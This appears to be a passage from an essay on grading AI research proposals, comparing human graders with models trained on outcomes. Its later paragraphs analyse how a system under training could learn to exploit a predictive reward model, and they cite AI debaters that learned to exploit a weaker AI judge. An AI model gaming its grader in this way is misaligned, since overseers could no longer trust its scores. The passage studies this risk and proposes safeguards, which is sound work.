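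Practice may improve graders' accuracy more than help does. In a later round of the fact-checking study, people from the same pool checked sentences without help and were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, though the better raters may also have been more likely to return. By then, showing people the evidence no longer made them more accurate, and showing them the full output with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

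A company that wants good grades now and better graders later could ask graders for a grade, show them the AI's evidence, and then ask for a second grade. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people deferred less to AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it. The first grade would also show the company how well each grader does alone. The company would still need answers from another source to know whether the second grade was better.

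### Replacing graders with models trained on outcomes

If people can't get enough feedback, a company could train a model on the outcomes and let it do the grading. Wen and colleagues suggest using their trained model this way, as a reward model for AI systems that propose research ideas.

This would meet the condition of practice with feedback better than any human grader could, but it would also bring back outcome supervision in a different form. The system that proposes ideas would learn from a prediction of its results instead of from someone's judgment of its reasoning. Anything that raised the prediction would be rewarded, whether or not a person could see why it should work.

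If a model predicts a proposal's outcome and no experiment is run, a system has no measurement to tamper with, but it can still learn to write proposals that the predictive model overrates. Suppose the model's scores are linearly related to the true value of proposals, with a correlation of 0.6. Proposals that score three standard deviations above average can then be expected to be only 1.8 standard deviations above average in true value. The other 1.2 standard deviations are error, and training selects for the error along with the value.

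The true gap could be wider, because training may produce proposals unlike any the model has learned from. Wen and colleagues tested their model for reliance on superficial features, but only with methods written up by people who didn't know about the model. A system under training would in effect search for features that the tests had missed. Similarly, Carro and colleagues mention that when researchers trained AI debaters against a weaker AI judge, accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

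The usual protection is to keep collecting outcomes. Researchers could carry out a random sample of the new proposals, see whether the high-scoring ones do better, and retrain the model when they don't. This might take days or weeks in AI research, but it would take thirty years for a thirty-year policy. There are also too few past outcomes for such policies to train a good model.

A more cautious company could keep human graders and use the model only to choose between proposals the graders consider about equally good, as in the mixture Stuhlmüller and Byun described. The system would then gain less from fooling the model, because it would first have to satisfy a grader who had read the reasoning. But the grader could also reject good ideas whose merits she had never learned to recognise.
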